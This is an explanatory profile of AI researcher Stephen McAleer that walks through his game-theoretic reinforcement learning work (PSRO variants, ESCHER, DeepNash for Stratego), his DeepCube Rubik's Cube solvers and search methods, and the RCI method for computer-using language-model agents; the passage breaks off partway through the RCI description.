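# Stephen McAleer on agent safety, game-theoretic reinforcement learning and AI timelines

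## McAleer's career and the terms his research uses

Stephen McAleer is a computer scientist who works on AI safety at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He previously worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and before that did academic research on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Most of his best-known academic papers deal with games, particularly how to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A version of that problem arises in AI safety, where a monitor has to work against a system that may be trying to evade it. In January 2025, while at OpenAI, he remarked publicly on creating superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work), and the technology press treated the remark as news about the company.

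### Career

McAleer studied mathematics and economics at Arizona State University from 2013 to 2017, and for much of that time he seemed headed for a career in finance. His CV lists two summers at Goldman Sachs, in investment management in 2015 and investment banking in 2016, and says he was president of a training programme for aspiring bankers. In his final year he joined two of the university's laboratories to work on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) for computer vision and biology.

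In 2017 he moved to the University of California, Irvine, where he took a master's degree in 2019 and then a doctorate under Pierre Baldi. Baldi's laboratory both studied deep learning and applied it to the sciences, so McAleer's early publications range widely and include papers on diagnosing faults in machinery, imaging tissue with less light, and a proposed neutrino telescope. He shared first authorship with Forest Agostinelli and Alexander Shmakov on the work that attracted press coverage, a program that taught itself to solve the Rubik's Cube. He also did two research internships during the doctorate. He spent the summer of 2019 at Intel's AI group in San Diego, working on reinforcement learning with several agents, and in 2021 he worked remotely for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advised by Laurent Orseau and Marc Lanctot.

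His CV gives 2021 as the end of his doctorate, but the computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Stephen McAleer*, dates the thesis to 2022. The thesis is titled "Sequential Decision Making in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Domains". In a sequential decision problem, each choice changes the situation for the next one. Solving a Rubik's Cube is a single-agent problem of this kind because the solver has no opponent, while playing a board game is a multi-agent one.

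McAleer joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher with Tuomas Sandholm, whose group had built Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at two-player poker. He was still there on 10 November 2023, when he gave a talk at Harvard. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, McAleer (2023) described the field as the study of reinforcement learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, a term defined below using rock-paper-scissors.

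The exact dates of his next two moves are less clear. He joined OpenAI within the fourteen months after the Harvard talk, because Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI* places him in safety research there and reproduces his superintelligence post of 4 January 2025. By mid-December 2025 he was at Anthropic. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, a list of mentors at a training programme for safety researchers, places him on the company's Alignment Science team, so he must have changed employers during 2025. Some biographies are out of date. MATS's *Stephen McAleer* names Anthropic as his employer at the top, but the older text below describes him as a researcher at OpenAI studying how to align and control superintelligence. His old homepage still lists him at Carnegie Mellon.

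On that homepage, McAleer wrote that his long-term goal was an agent able to "accomplish any task that a human can perform on a computer". He was describing a capability, without mentioning safety, and a very broad one, since it would include most office work. Reinforcement learning is a natural approach because using a computer involves choosing actions one after another, with each click changing what is on the screen. Yet of the six papers he listed there as representative, only one is about using computers. Four are about games with an opponent, and one is about the Rubik's Cube.

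Nearly everything McAleer has published is joint work, so author order is a useful guide to his role. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last usually supervised it. Of the 30 conference papers listed under his name at dblp in August 2025, McAleer is first author on six and last on four. Those four appeared in 2023 or 2024, which fits a researcher who had started to direct other people's projects. The speaker's biography for the Harvard talk credits his research with leading to the first algorithm to play the board game Stratego at expert level. The Stratego paper has 34 authors, and McAleer is the eleventh, so that description is fair only if "his research" includes work done largely by others.

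### Policies, best responses and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand and already contains most of the ideas in McAleer's game papers. Suppose that the winner of a round gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie gives 0. A player's score then depends on the two moves as follows:

| Player's move | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
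| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. (Game theorists say "strategy", which means the same thing here.) Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy for it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1: *r* for rock, *p* for paper and *s* for scissors. In chess or Stratego, a policy has to cover an enormous number of situations, and in practice it is a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs probabilities.

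If the opponent plays rock every time, a reinforcement learner that tries all three moves and tracks its rewards will soon settle on paper and win 1 point per round. Paper is the best response to "always rock", meaning the strategy that earns the most against that fixed opponent. To the learner, an opponent who never changes is part of the environment, like the mechanics of a Rubik's Cube. Finding a best response is therefore a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Much of the research that applies reinforcement learning to games relies on this.

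A strategy's exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can win against it, beyond the value of the game. The value is what a player can expect to win when both sides play perfectly. Rock-paper-scissors treats the two players alike, so its value is 0. "Always rock" loses 1 per round to paper, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible in this game.

For a general policy, the table gives the opponent's average winnings from each move:

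- paper earns *r* − *s*, because it beats rock and loses to scissors
- scissors earns *p* − *r*
- rock earns *s* − *p*

The exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. If someone plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, playing paper against them earns an average of 1/2 − 1/4, so their policy has an exploitability of 1/4. This is better than "always rock", but an opponent can still make money from it over many rounds. The three numbers always add up to zero, so the largest can never be negative, and it is zero only if all three are, which requires *r*, *p* and *s* to be equal. The uniform mixture, which plays each move with probability one third, is therefore the only policy with an exploitability of 0.

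When both players use the uniform mixture, neither can do better by switching. A set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the value of the game on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, or to games in which both sides can gain together. In those games, a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly because the others are following a different equilibrium.

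Even where the guarantee holds, a strategy with low exploitability can miss chances to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. A player who switches to paper beats that person but takes on an exploitability of 1. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. In poker, an equilibrium strategy does profit from an opponent who makes outright blunders, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. Low exploitability is the right aim when the opponent is strong, unknown or able to adapt, but it is unambitious against a weak opponent whose habits are easy to predict.

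Exploitability is hard to measure in a large game. Nobody can calculate the exact best response to a Stratego policy, so researchers may have to train an opponent against the policy and see how much it wins. The result is only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If the opponent wins a lot, the policy has a weakness, but if it wins nothing, the policy may be sound or the training may have failed to find its weakness.

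### Why self-play can go round in circles

Self-play means training a policy by having it play against itself or its earlier versions. This requires no human experts, and the policy's opponents get stronger as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way.

The simplest form of self-play fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns the best response, which is paper. Version 3 then learns to play scissors, and version 4 learns to play rock, so three rounds of training lead back to the starting strategy. The usual progress chart would show each new version beating the one before it, yet every version has an exploitability of 1. This happens because the strategies can't be ranked from worst to best by which one beats which. Most chess players can roughly be ranked that way, so in chess, beating an earlier version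 is good evidence of improvement.

The cycle can persist even when the learner changes its policy gradually instead of jumping. Under one standard rule, each move's probability grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to the move's average payoff against the current policy. That payoff is *s* − *p* for rock, *r* − *s* for paper and *p* − *r* for scissors. The three rates add up to zero, so in the idealised case of infinitely small steps, the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. The product is 1/27 at the equilibrium, where all three moves are equally likely. It is 1/32 for a learner that starts with rock at one half and the others at one quarter, so that learner can never reach the equilibrium. Its policy leans towards rock, then paper, then scissors, and circles the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

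Versions 1, 2 and 3 are each as exploitable as a policy can be, but a player who picks one of them at random before every round is playing the uniform mixture, which nobody can exploit. For this reason, several of the algorithms McAleer worked on keep the old versions, and are designed mainly to choose which new ones to add and how to mix old and new.

### Imperfect information

In a game of imperfect information, at least one player has to act without knowing some fact that matters, such as the other's cards. Chess is not one, because both players see the whole board. Rock-paper-scissors is one, though only loosely, because neither player knows what the other is about to throw. A simplified poker hand is enough to show what difference the missing information makes.

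Ann and Bea each put one chip in the pot. Both know that Bea holds a king. Ann is equally likely to draw an ace, which beats the king, or a queen, which loses to it, and she looks at her card without showing it. She can then check or bet one more chip. If she checks, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Bea can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

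With an ace, Ann should always bet, because checking wins her one chip and betting wins her one or two. With a queen, she loses one chip for certain if she checks. If she bets, which is a bluff, she wins one chip if Bea folds and loses two if Bea calls. Let *b* be the probability that Ann bets when she has the queen. If Bea always folds to a bet, Ann's average over both cards is *b* chips per hand. If Bea always calls, it is (1 − *b*)/2. Bea can choose whichever is worse for Ann, so Ann can count on only the smaller of the two, and she makes that as large as possible by setting them equal. This gives *b* = 1/3, so she should bluff with one queen in three. She then wins a third of a chip per hand on average no matter what Bea does. Bea can hold her to that amount by calling two bets in three.

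The value of this game to Ann is therefore 1/3, not 0, so the definition of exploitability has to subtract it. If Ann never bluffs, Bea will fold to every bet and Ann will only break even, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1/3. Bluffing with every queen has the same exploitability, because Bea will then call every bet.

When Ann bets, Bea sees only her own king and a one-chip bet, whether Ann has the ace or the queen, so she needs a single rule for both cases. Bea should call if Ann bluffs with more than a third of her queens and fold if Ann bluffs with fewer, so the correct decision depends on what Ann would have done with a card she may not be holding. In chess the best move depends on the position alone, so a program can look ahead from the current board and ignore how the game got there. A poker program that did only this could not tell how often a bet is a bluff. Stratego poses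 the same difficulty on a far larger scale, because each player begins without knowing the rank of any of the opponent's forty pieces.

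## Finding game strategies that opponents cannot exploit

In his 2023 Harvard talk, McAleer divided game-theoretic reinforcement learning into three classes of method, based on double oracle, counterfactual regret minimisation and policy gradients. His papers cover all three. In two-player zero-sum games, all three kinds of method aim for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side's strategy is exploitable. Double oracle methods collect whole strategies, regret methods keep a running score for each action at each decision point, and policy-gradient methods adjust a single policy.

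### Double oracle: collecting strategies

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, begins with a restricted game in which each player has only one or a few strategies. It finds an equilibrium of this game, computes each player's best response to that equilibrium in the full game, adds the responses to the restricted game and repeats. It stops when no best response improves on the equilibrium. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted double oracle to games too large to write down. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates how the policies fare against each other by having them play.

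A lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors shows the steps. Paper beats rock by 1 and rock beats scissors by 1, as usual, but scissors beats paper by 2. Starting from rock, PSRO with exact best responses goes as follows:

| Round | Policies in the set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 2 |
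| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/2 rock, 1/4 paper, 1/4 scissors | nothing wins | 0 |

In round 2 the restricted game contains only rock and paper, so always playing paper is optimal in that game. But scissors wins 2 against paper, so the second answer is worse than the first. In round 3, the expected payoff against the mixture is 1/4 − 1/4 for rock, 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 for paper and 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 for scissors, all of which equal 0.

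Each round that doesn't end the process adds a missing strategy, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies, so the process must end at an equilibrium. This guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games and assumes exact best responses, whereas deep reinforcement learning finds approximate ones of no guaranteed quality. In the worst case, PSRO also has to add every deterministic strategy, which is infeasible in a large game. In practice people stop it early, and they could easily stop at the equivalent of round 2.

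McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, fix this by choosing the mixture of existing policies that is least exploitable by any strategy in the full game, instead of solving the restricted game. Suppose that in round 2 the mixture plays paper with probability *p* and rock otherwise. An opponent wins 1 − *p* on average by playing paper and 3*p* − 1 by playing scissors. The larger of these is smallest at *p* = 1/2, so the method picks half rock and half paper, with an exploitability of 1/2. Exploitability now goes 1, 1/2, 0. It can never rise, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next.

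Against half rock and half paper, paper and scissors are both best responses, but paper is already in the set. A program that kept choosing paper would be stuck at 1/2, so the exact algorithm must choose a best response it doesn't yet have. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be hard to ensure when reinforcement learning produces the responses. The proof also doesn't cover their large-scale version, which only approximates the least exploitable mixture by training one opponent continuously and adjusting the mixture against that opponent as it improves.

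The anytime version of PSRO usually worked as intended in their experiments. On a game with continuous actions, PSRO took about five million training games to become no more exploitable than its random starting policy, while the anytime version stayed less exploitable than PSRO throughout. On Leduc poker, a small research game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds, the anytime version mostly just made exploitability change more smoothly during training when deep networks learned the responses. With simpler learners it clearly beat PSRO, but it still finished far more exploitable than the regret methods described below would have been.

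PSRO is also slow because it trains one best response at a time. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several at once in a queue. The first policy in the queue plays against the equilibrium mixture of the finished policies, as in PSRO. Each later policy plays against a mixture that also includes the policies ahead of it, which are still changing. When the first policy stops improving, it joins the finished set and the next one takes its place, having already learned basics such as how to read the board. No policy becomes final until it has trained against finished policies alone, so with exact best responses the method is equivalent to double oracle and keeps its guarantee.

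An earlier parallel method, Rectified PSRO, can miss a winning strategy. It trains each policy only against those it already beats or ties with. McAleer and colleagues give a counterexample with rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move that beats each of the other three by 2/5. Rectified PSRO finds the first three moves and stops before finding the fourth.

Their main test was Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO won 81% of its games against the program Asmodeus, 70% against Celsius, 69% against Vixen and 65% against Celsius1.1. These were the best programs available, but programs of this kind could not beat even intermediate human players. The wins are therefore weak evidence of how well Pipeline PSRO plays, though they are good evidence that it can handle a big game.

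Both versions of PSRO choose a policy from the mixture before the game starts and follow it to the end. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *XDO* how wasteful this can be, using a game in which player 1 picks one of two tables and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there. A deterministic strategy for player 2 specifies a move for each table, so there are nine, and with ten tables there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Three of the nine would be enough (the same move at both tables, with each move equally likely), but best responses do not reliably lead PSRO to those three. In 122 of 150 trials, it collected all nine.

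XDO, short for extensive-form double oracle, mixes at every decision point instead. At each one it allows any action that some policy in the set would take there, then solves the resulting game. It can therefore combine one policy's move at the first table with another's at the second. Every round before the last adds at least one new action, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of decision points, while the best known upper bound for PSRO grows exponentially. On Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. It brought the two players' combined exploitability down to 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds PSRO needed.

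Counting rounds makes XDO look more efficient than it is, though, because each of its rounds involves solving a larger game. Tang, Dinh and colleagues, including McAleer, later found in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) that the total amount of play XDO needs can still be exponential in the worst case, because XDO keeps halving the error it tolerates and each halving requires much more computation. XDO's lead over PSRO also narrowed when neural networks replaced exact best responses.

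All of these methods add deterministic policies, and an equilibrium that mixes many moves may need many of them. In the lopsided game, adding a single mixed policy of 1/2 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/4 scissors would have solved the game in one round, but finding that policy is the original problem. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, roughly approximate it. In each round they train an extra policy against an opponent that is itself still learning. The extra policy keeps changing in response, so its average over the round is a mixture of many responses. They add that average to the set along with the usual best response. Both learn from the same games, though the extra network takes more computing time.

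On Leduc poker, Self-Play PSRO had much lower exploitability than Anytime PSRO from the first round, and it made similar early gains on small versions of Battleship and the card game Goofspiel. But the average is not guaranteed to be near an equilibrium, and Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues therefore switch to Anytime PSRO partway through, though they say they have no principled rule for when to switch. McAleer was first author of all four of these extensions of PSRO, jointly with John Lanier on Pipeline PSRO.

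### Regret minimisation: keeping score of missed chances

Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Suppose that over ten rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors an opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, while the player breaks even. Playing paper every time, the best fixed move, would have won five rounds and lost two, so the player's regret is 3, or 0.3 per round. A regret-minimising algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero against any opponent. Regret matching, one simple way to do this, plays each action in proportion to how much more it would have earned than the player did, and skips actions that would have earned no more.

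When two such algorithms play each other in a two-player zero-sum game, their actual earnings cancel out, so their average regrets add up to the total they could have won if each had played a best response to the other's average strategy. That total is the combined exploitability of the two average strategies, so if average regret goes to zero, exploitability does too. The policies themselves can keep cycling, like the self-play learner in rock-paper-scissors, because only their averages have to converge.

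Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this separately at each decision point. It weights each regret by how likely the opponent's choices and the luck of the cards were to lead to that point, ignoring how likely the player's own choices were to do so. Every superhuman poker program up to 2022 used some version of CFR, according to *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022). Plain CFR has to cover every possible line of play on each pass, which is impossible in a game as large as Stratego, so other versions play out single games and estimate the regrets from the results.

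These methods have high variance because they correct for rarely reached positions with importance sampling, which divides each result by the probability of reaching it. If a line of play is worth 1 point and occurs once in 1,000 games, the estimate is 1,000 in that one game and 0 in the other 999. This is right on average but has a variance of 999. If a line takes 20 moves, each picked at random from 10 options, the variance is about 10²⁰. A neural network trained on these estimates gets almost all zeros and, very rarely, a huge value.

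ESCHER avoids the division by making two changes:

- When it is collecting data to update a player, it picks that player's moves from a fixed policy, such as choosing uniformly at random, that stays the same throughout training. Rarely visited decision points still get smaller regret totals, but each is too small by a constant factor. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between actions at the same decision point, so the factor makes no difference and there is no need to divide it out.
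- It does not use the final result of the game to estimate regret. A second network learns to predict how the game will turn out from the complete position, including what is hidden from the players. The regret for an action is its predicted value minus the average predicted value of the current policy. The policy that comes out at the end still uses only what a player can see.

On a 5 × 5 board of Dark Hex, a connection game in which players cannot see each other's moves, the variance of the regret estimates was 0.13 for ESCHER and about 530 million for DREAM, the leading earlier method of this type. Adding importance sampling back to ESCHER raised its variance to about 200,000.

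McAleer and colleagues then played ESCHER against DREAM and neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains best responses to an average of past policies. The three performed similarly at a hidden-move version of noughts and crosses. ESCHER did better at Dark Hex, and it won more than 90% of its games at dark chess, in which players see only part of the board. Both rivals played dark chess no better than random, so beating them shows only that ESCHER learned something about the game. These games are too large to measure exploitability exactly, so it is unknown how close ESCHER came to an equilibrium.

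The proof covers a simpler version of ESCHER that uses a table instead of the regret network and assumes perfect predictions of the outcome. With high probability, this version's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret goes to zero. But the bound gets worse the less often the least visited decision point is reached, which is extremely rarely in a very large game. Part of the drawback of avoiding importance sampling therefore reappears in the bound.

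### Policy gradients: DeepNash and Stratego

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they earn more than the policy's average and less likely if they earn less. The gradual learning rule that circled the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is the idealised form of this method. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a Stratego program that stops the circling by changing the reward. McAleer was one of the paper's many co-authors.

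The new reward penalizes a player for deviating from a reference policy. If the current policy plays an action with probability π and the reference policy plays it with probability ρ, the player loses η × log(π/ρ) for taking that action, where η is a positive constant. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game is still zero-sum. With a uniform reference policy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the payoff for rock changes from *s* − *p* to *s* − *p* − η log(3*r*), and the payoffs for the other two moves change in the same way. The product *r* × *p* × *s*, which stayed constant without the penalty, now rises whenever the three probabilities are unequal, so the learner spirals inwards to the equilibrium.

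In that example the reference policy was already the equilibrium. Normally the learner settles on a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium. The algorithm then makes the compromise its new reference and repeats the process, and the compromises converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. When the reference is 99.9% heads, the first compromise has one player showing heads about 90% of the time and the other 26%, and later rounds move closer to half. A larger η makes each round faster and more stable but also keeps the compromise closer to the old reference, so more rounds are needed.

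DeepNash does all this with a neural network that learns only from games against itself. Unlike chess programs, it doesn't search ahead, because each Stratego player can set up their pieces in about 10⁶⁶ ways. The network gives every legal move at least a tiny probability, even terrible ones, so a patient opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth until DeepNash blundered. To prevent this, the team removed the least likely moves and added a few rules to catch obvious mistakes during play.

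In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. It had learned to bluff. In one game it chased a strong piece with a low-ranking scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece, and the opponent lost a spy trying to capture the scout.

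Fifty games is a small sample, so the true win rate against those players could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Still, the ranking is strong evidence of expert play. The evidence that DeepNash is close to an equilibrium is much weaker. The convergence proof assumes exact updates, which a neural network only approximates, and nobody can check the result against an exact best response. An opponent who studied DeepNash for months might find a weakness that 50 games did not reveal. In his talk abstract, McAleer promised to show how methods from all three classes could reach expert level at Stratego, but of the systems described here, only DeepNash has a published result against expert human players.

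### Teams, mediators and shared interests

McAleer has worked on several kinds of games that are not simply one player against another. *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends PSRO to games such as bridge, where partners can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk during play. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) lets players hand their decisions to a mediator that tries to help those who delegate without making any of them worse off. The team tested the mediator in experiments and left guarantees to future work. In a Markov potential game, a single shared function tracks how much any player gains by changing policy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proved that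 players who learn separately in such games reach an equilibrium if their steps are small enough, and *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later proved a faster rate. Games like these can have many equilibria, some much better than others. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023, with McAleer fifth of ten authors) turns the search for the best one into a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side proposes an equilibrium and the other looks for a player who would profit by breaking it. Zero-sum methods can then be used again, and the team applied PSRO with deep networks to design a multi-stage auction.

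## From puzzle search to agents that use computers

DeepNash plays Stratego without looking ahead, because too much of the board is hidden. A Rubik's Cube is fully visible and has no opponent, so a program can try out long sequences of moves before committing to any. But there are far too many sequences to try them all, so the program needs a way to judge which ones are promising. In McAleer's earliest well-known papers, a neural network learns to do this. In his later work on language-model agents (language models that act in software over many steps), a language model does it by criticising or scoring possible steps.

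### Learning the Rubik's Cube from the solved end

The Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one of them is solved. A player can turn any of the six faces a quarter turn in either direction, which gives 12 moves, and any position can be solved in 26 moves or fewer. An ordinary reinforcement learner starts by acting at random and learns from whatever rewards it finds. This works in chess because every game ends, so even random play produces some wins and losses, but random turns of a cube can go on forever without solving it. At a billion random turns a second, a learner would take more than a thousand years on average to reach the solved position once, and it would get no reward to learn from until then.

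McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, avoided this problem by scrambling a solved cube with random moves and training the network on the positions along the way. Some of those positions are only a turn or two from solved, so looking one move ahead is enough to find the reward.

The way the signal spreads is easiest to see in the second version of their system, in which the network estimates how many moves remain. Call its estimate for a position *J*, and fix *J* at 0 for the solved cube. For each training position, the program applies all 12 moves, gets the network's estimates for the 12 resulting positions, and trains the network towards a new target:

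new *J* = 1 + the smallest of the 12 estimates

A cube one turn from solved has the solved cube among its 12 neighbours, so its target is 1 + 0 = 1. Once the network has learned this, cubes two turns away get a target of 2, then cubes three turns away get a target of 3, and so on. Training requires no true distances or human solutions.

The first version, DeepCube, instead gave a reward of +1 for reaching the solved cube and −1 for every other move, and its network suggested promising moves as well as rating positions. Training sometimes broke down completely because the network was learning from its own early, unreliable estimates. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration*, the conference version of the work, McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues (2019) addressed this by weighting each training position by 1/*D*, where *D* is the number of scrambling moves used to make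 it. This gave more weight to positions near the solved cube, where the network's targets were most reliable.

DeepCube solved cubes using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences and mostly explores branches that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely visited. It solved all 640 test cubes, with a median solution of 30 moves and a median time of 10 minutes. A standard program designed around the cube's mathematics took under a second per cube, although DeepCube's solutions were at least as short in 55% of cases. DeepCube mattered because it was the first program to solve the cube by reinforcement learning, as the later paper *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) acknowledges.

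### DeepCubeA and A* search

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, replaced the tree search with a form of A* search and called the new system DeepCubeA. A* keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the number of moves made so far and *h* is the estimated number remaining, which DeepCubeA gets from the network. The search repeatedly takes the position with the lowest score, applies every move to it and adds the resulting positions to the list.

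DeepCubeA multiplies *g* by a weight between 0 and 1 (0.6 for the cube). Suppose the list contains one position reached in 4 moves with an estimated 10 to go, and another reached in 9 moves with an estimated 6 to go. Plain A* scores them 14 and 15 and explores the first. With the weight, they score 12.4 and 11.4, so the search explores the second, which looks closer to being solved. Lowering the weight generally reduces the searching needed to find a solution, but the solution tends to be longer.

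The team tested DeepCubeA on 1,000 thoroughly scrambled cubes. It solved all of them and found a shortest possible solution for 60.3%. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two moves too long and the remaining 3.3% were four moves too long. It also solved every test position of the other puzzles the team tried:

| Puzzle | Average solution (moves) | Average time (seconds) | Solved by a shortest path |
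|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 21.5 | 24 | 60.3% |
| 15 puzzle (sliding tiles) | 52.0 | 10 | 99.4% |
| 24 puzzle | 89.5 | 19 | 97.0% |
| 35 puzzle | 125 | 28 | unknown |
| 48 puzzle | 253 | 74 | unknown |
| Lights Out, 7 × 7 | 24.3 | 3 | 100% |
| Sokoban | 32.9 | 2 | not reported |

The share is unknown for two puzzles because no available program could find their shortest solutions in a reasonable time. Even the high shares are experimental results and don't guarantee a shortest solution. Plain A* is certain to find a shortest path only if *h* never overestimates the distance. DeepCubeA's network overestimates it for about a third of cube positions, though seldom by more than one move.

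A specialised program still did better on the cube. It always found a shortest solution and took 2.2 seconds on average, but it relied on 182 gigabytes of lookup tables and a good deal of group theory. DeepCubeA's network took up 0.06 gigabytes and used no group theory, so the team could apply the method to other puzzles with few changes. On the 24 puzzle, DeepCubeA was much faster than the specialised solver, which took over an hour on average.

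However, the method requires an exact model of what each move does, a description of the goal and a way to work backwards from it. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them, so ordinary moves do not lead back from the goal. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore made their training positions by having the program pull boxes instead.

### Too many moves and too few successes

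A* needs a lot of computation when there are many possible moves. To explore one position, it applies every move and runs the network on every result, most of which it never explores. In *A\* Search Without Expansions*, Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues (2021) trained a network that estimates every move from a position in a single run. Their search keeps a list of positions paired with possible next moves, and carries out a move only when its pair reaches the top. McAleer was third of the five authors. They called the method AQ* search, and *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) calls it Q* search.

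To test it, the team added 1,872 compound moves, each made of two or three turns, to the cube's usual 12. With 157 times as many moves, Q* search took 3.7 times as long, while A* took 37 times as long. On this enlarged puzzle Q* was up to 129 times faster than A*, and its solutions were just as short on average. With only the usual 12 moves, Q* was faster by much less, and A* found very slightly shorter solutions.

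Proving theorems automatically involves a similar search, but the shortage of rewards is harder to fix. The prover assumes that a statement is false and combines known facts until it reaches a contradiction. A network can learn to choose which fact to use next, but if it learns only from finished proofs, it learns nothing from failed attempts. Programs can generate easier theorems for practice, but these may be very different from the ones people want proved.

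*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Anand and colleagues, 2022) describes how a theorem prover can learn from failed attempts. Suppose a prover runs out of time before showing that Alice is Dan's great-grandparent, but has worked out along the way that she is Charlie's grandparent. The attempt contains a complete proof of the second statement, so the system treats that statement as if it had been the goal. The steps that led to it become examples of good choices, and other deductions from the same attempt become examples of bad ones. One failed attempt can produce thousands of deductions, and each can serve as a substitute goal.

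McAleer was the fifth of nine authors on this DeepMind project. He already knew the technique from a 2019 paper on hindsight experience replay, listed on dblp, that he wrote with John Lanier and Pierre Baldi. The clearest evidence that hindsight helps comes from an earlier version of the theorem-proving paper, by Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), who thank McAleer for suggestions but do not list him as an author. In seven days, the system proved 753 of 1,116 problems without hindsight and 949 with it. E, a leading prover that people had refined by hand for almost two decades, proved 972.

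For the 2022 version, the team replaced E's own rules for choosing facts with the trained network. The resulting system was competitive with E at its best on three standard problem sets, and its proofs were nearly always shorter. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applied the same idea to a system that invents its own conjectures, and found it crucial for getting the system to prove steadily harder ones.

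### RCI: a model that criticises its own plan

Before 2023, the best programs for operating a computer with a keyboard and mouse learned each task from human demonstrations, a hand-written reward or both. McAleer's stated goal was an agent that can do anything a person can do on a computer, and this approach is impractical for such an agent because every new task needs new data. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) instead used an existing language model without further training. McAleer was the last and corresponding author.

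Their method is called recursive criticism and improvement, or RCI. In its basic form, the model answers a question, receives an instruction to find problems with its answer, and then receives another to improve the answer in light of those problems. For computer tasks, the team divided the choice of an action into three steps:

1. **Task grounding** makes the action suit the task. The model writes a plan, criticises it and rewrites it, then proposes the next action from the new plan.
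2. **State grounding** makes the action possible on the current screen. If the plan says to click on an email from Bob, the model finds the element of the web page that contains that email.
3. **Agent grounding** puts the action into a form that the software controlling the mouse and keyboard accepts. If the software would reject the command, the model has up to three tries at rewriting it.

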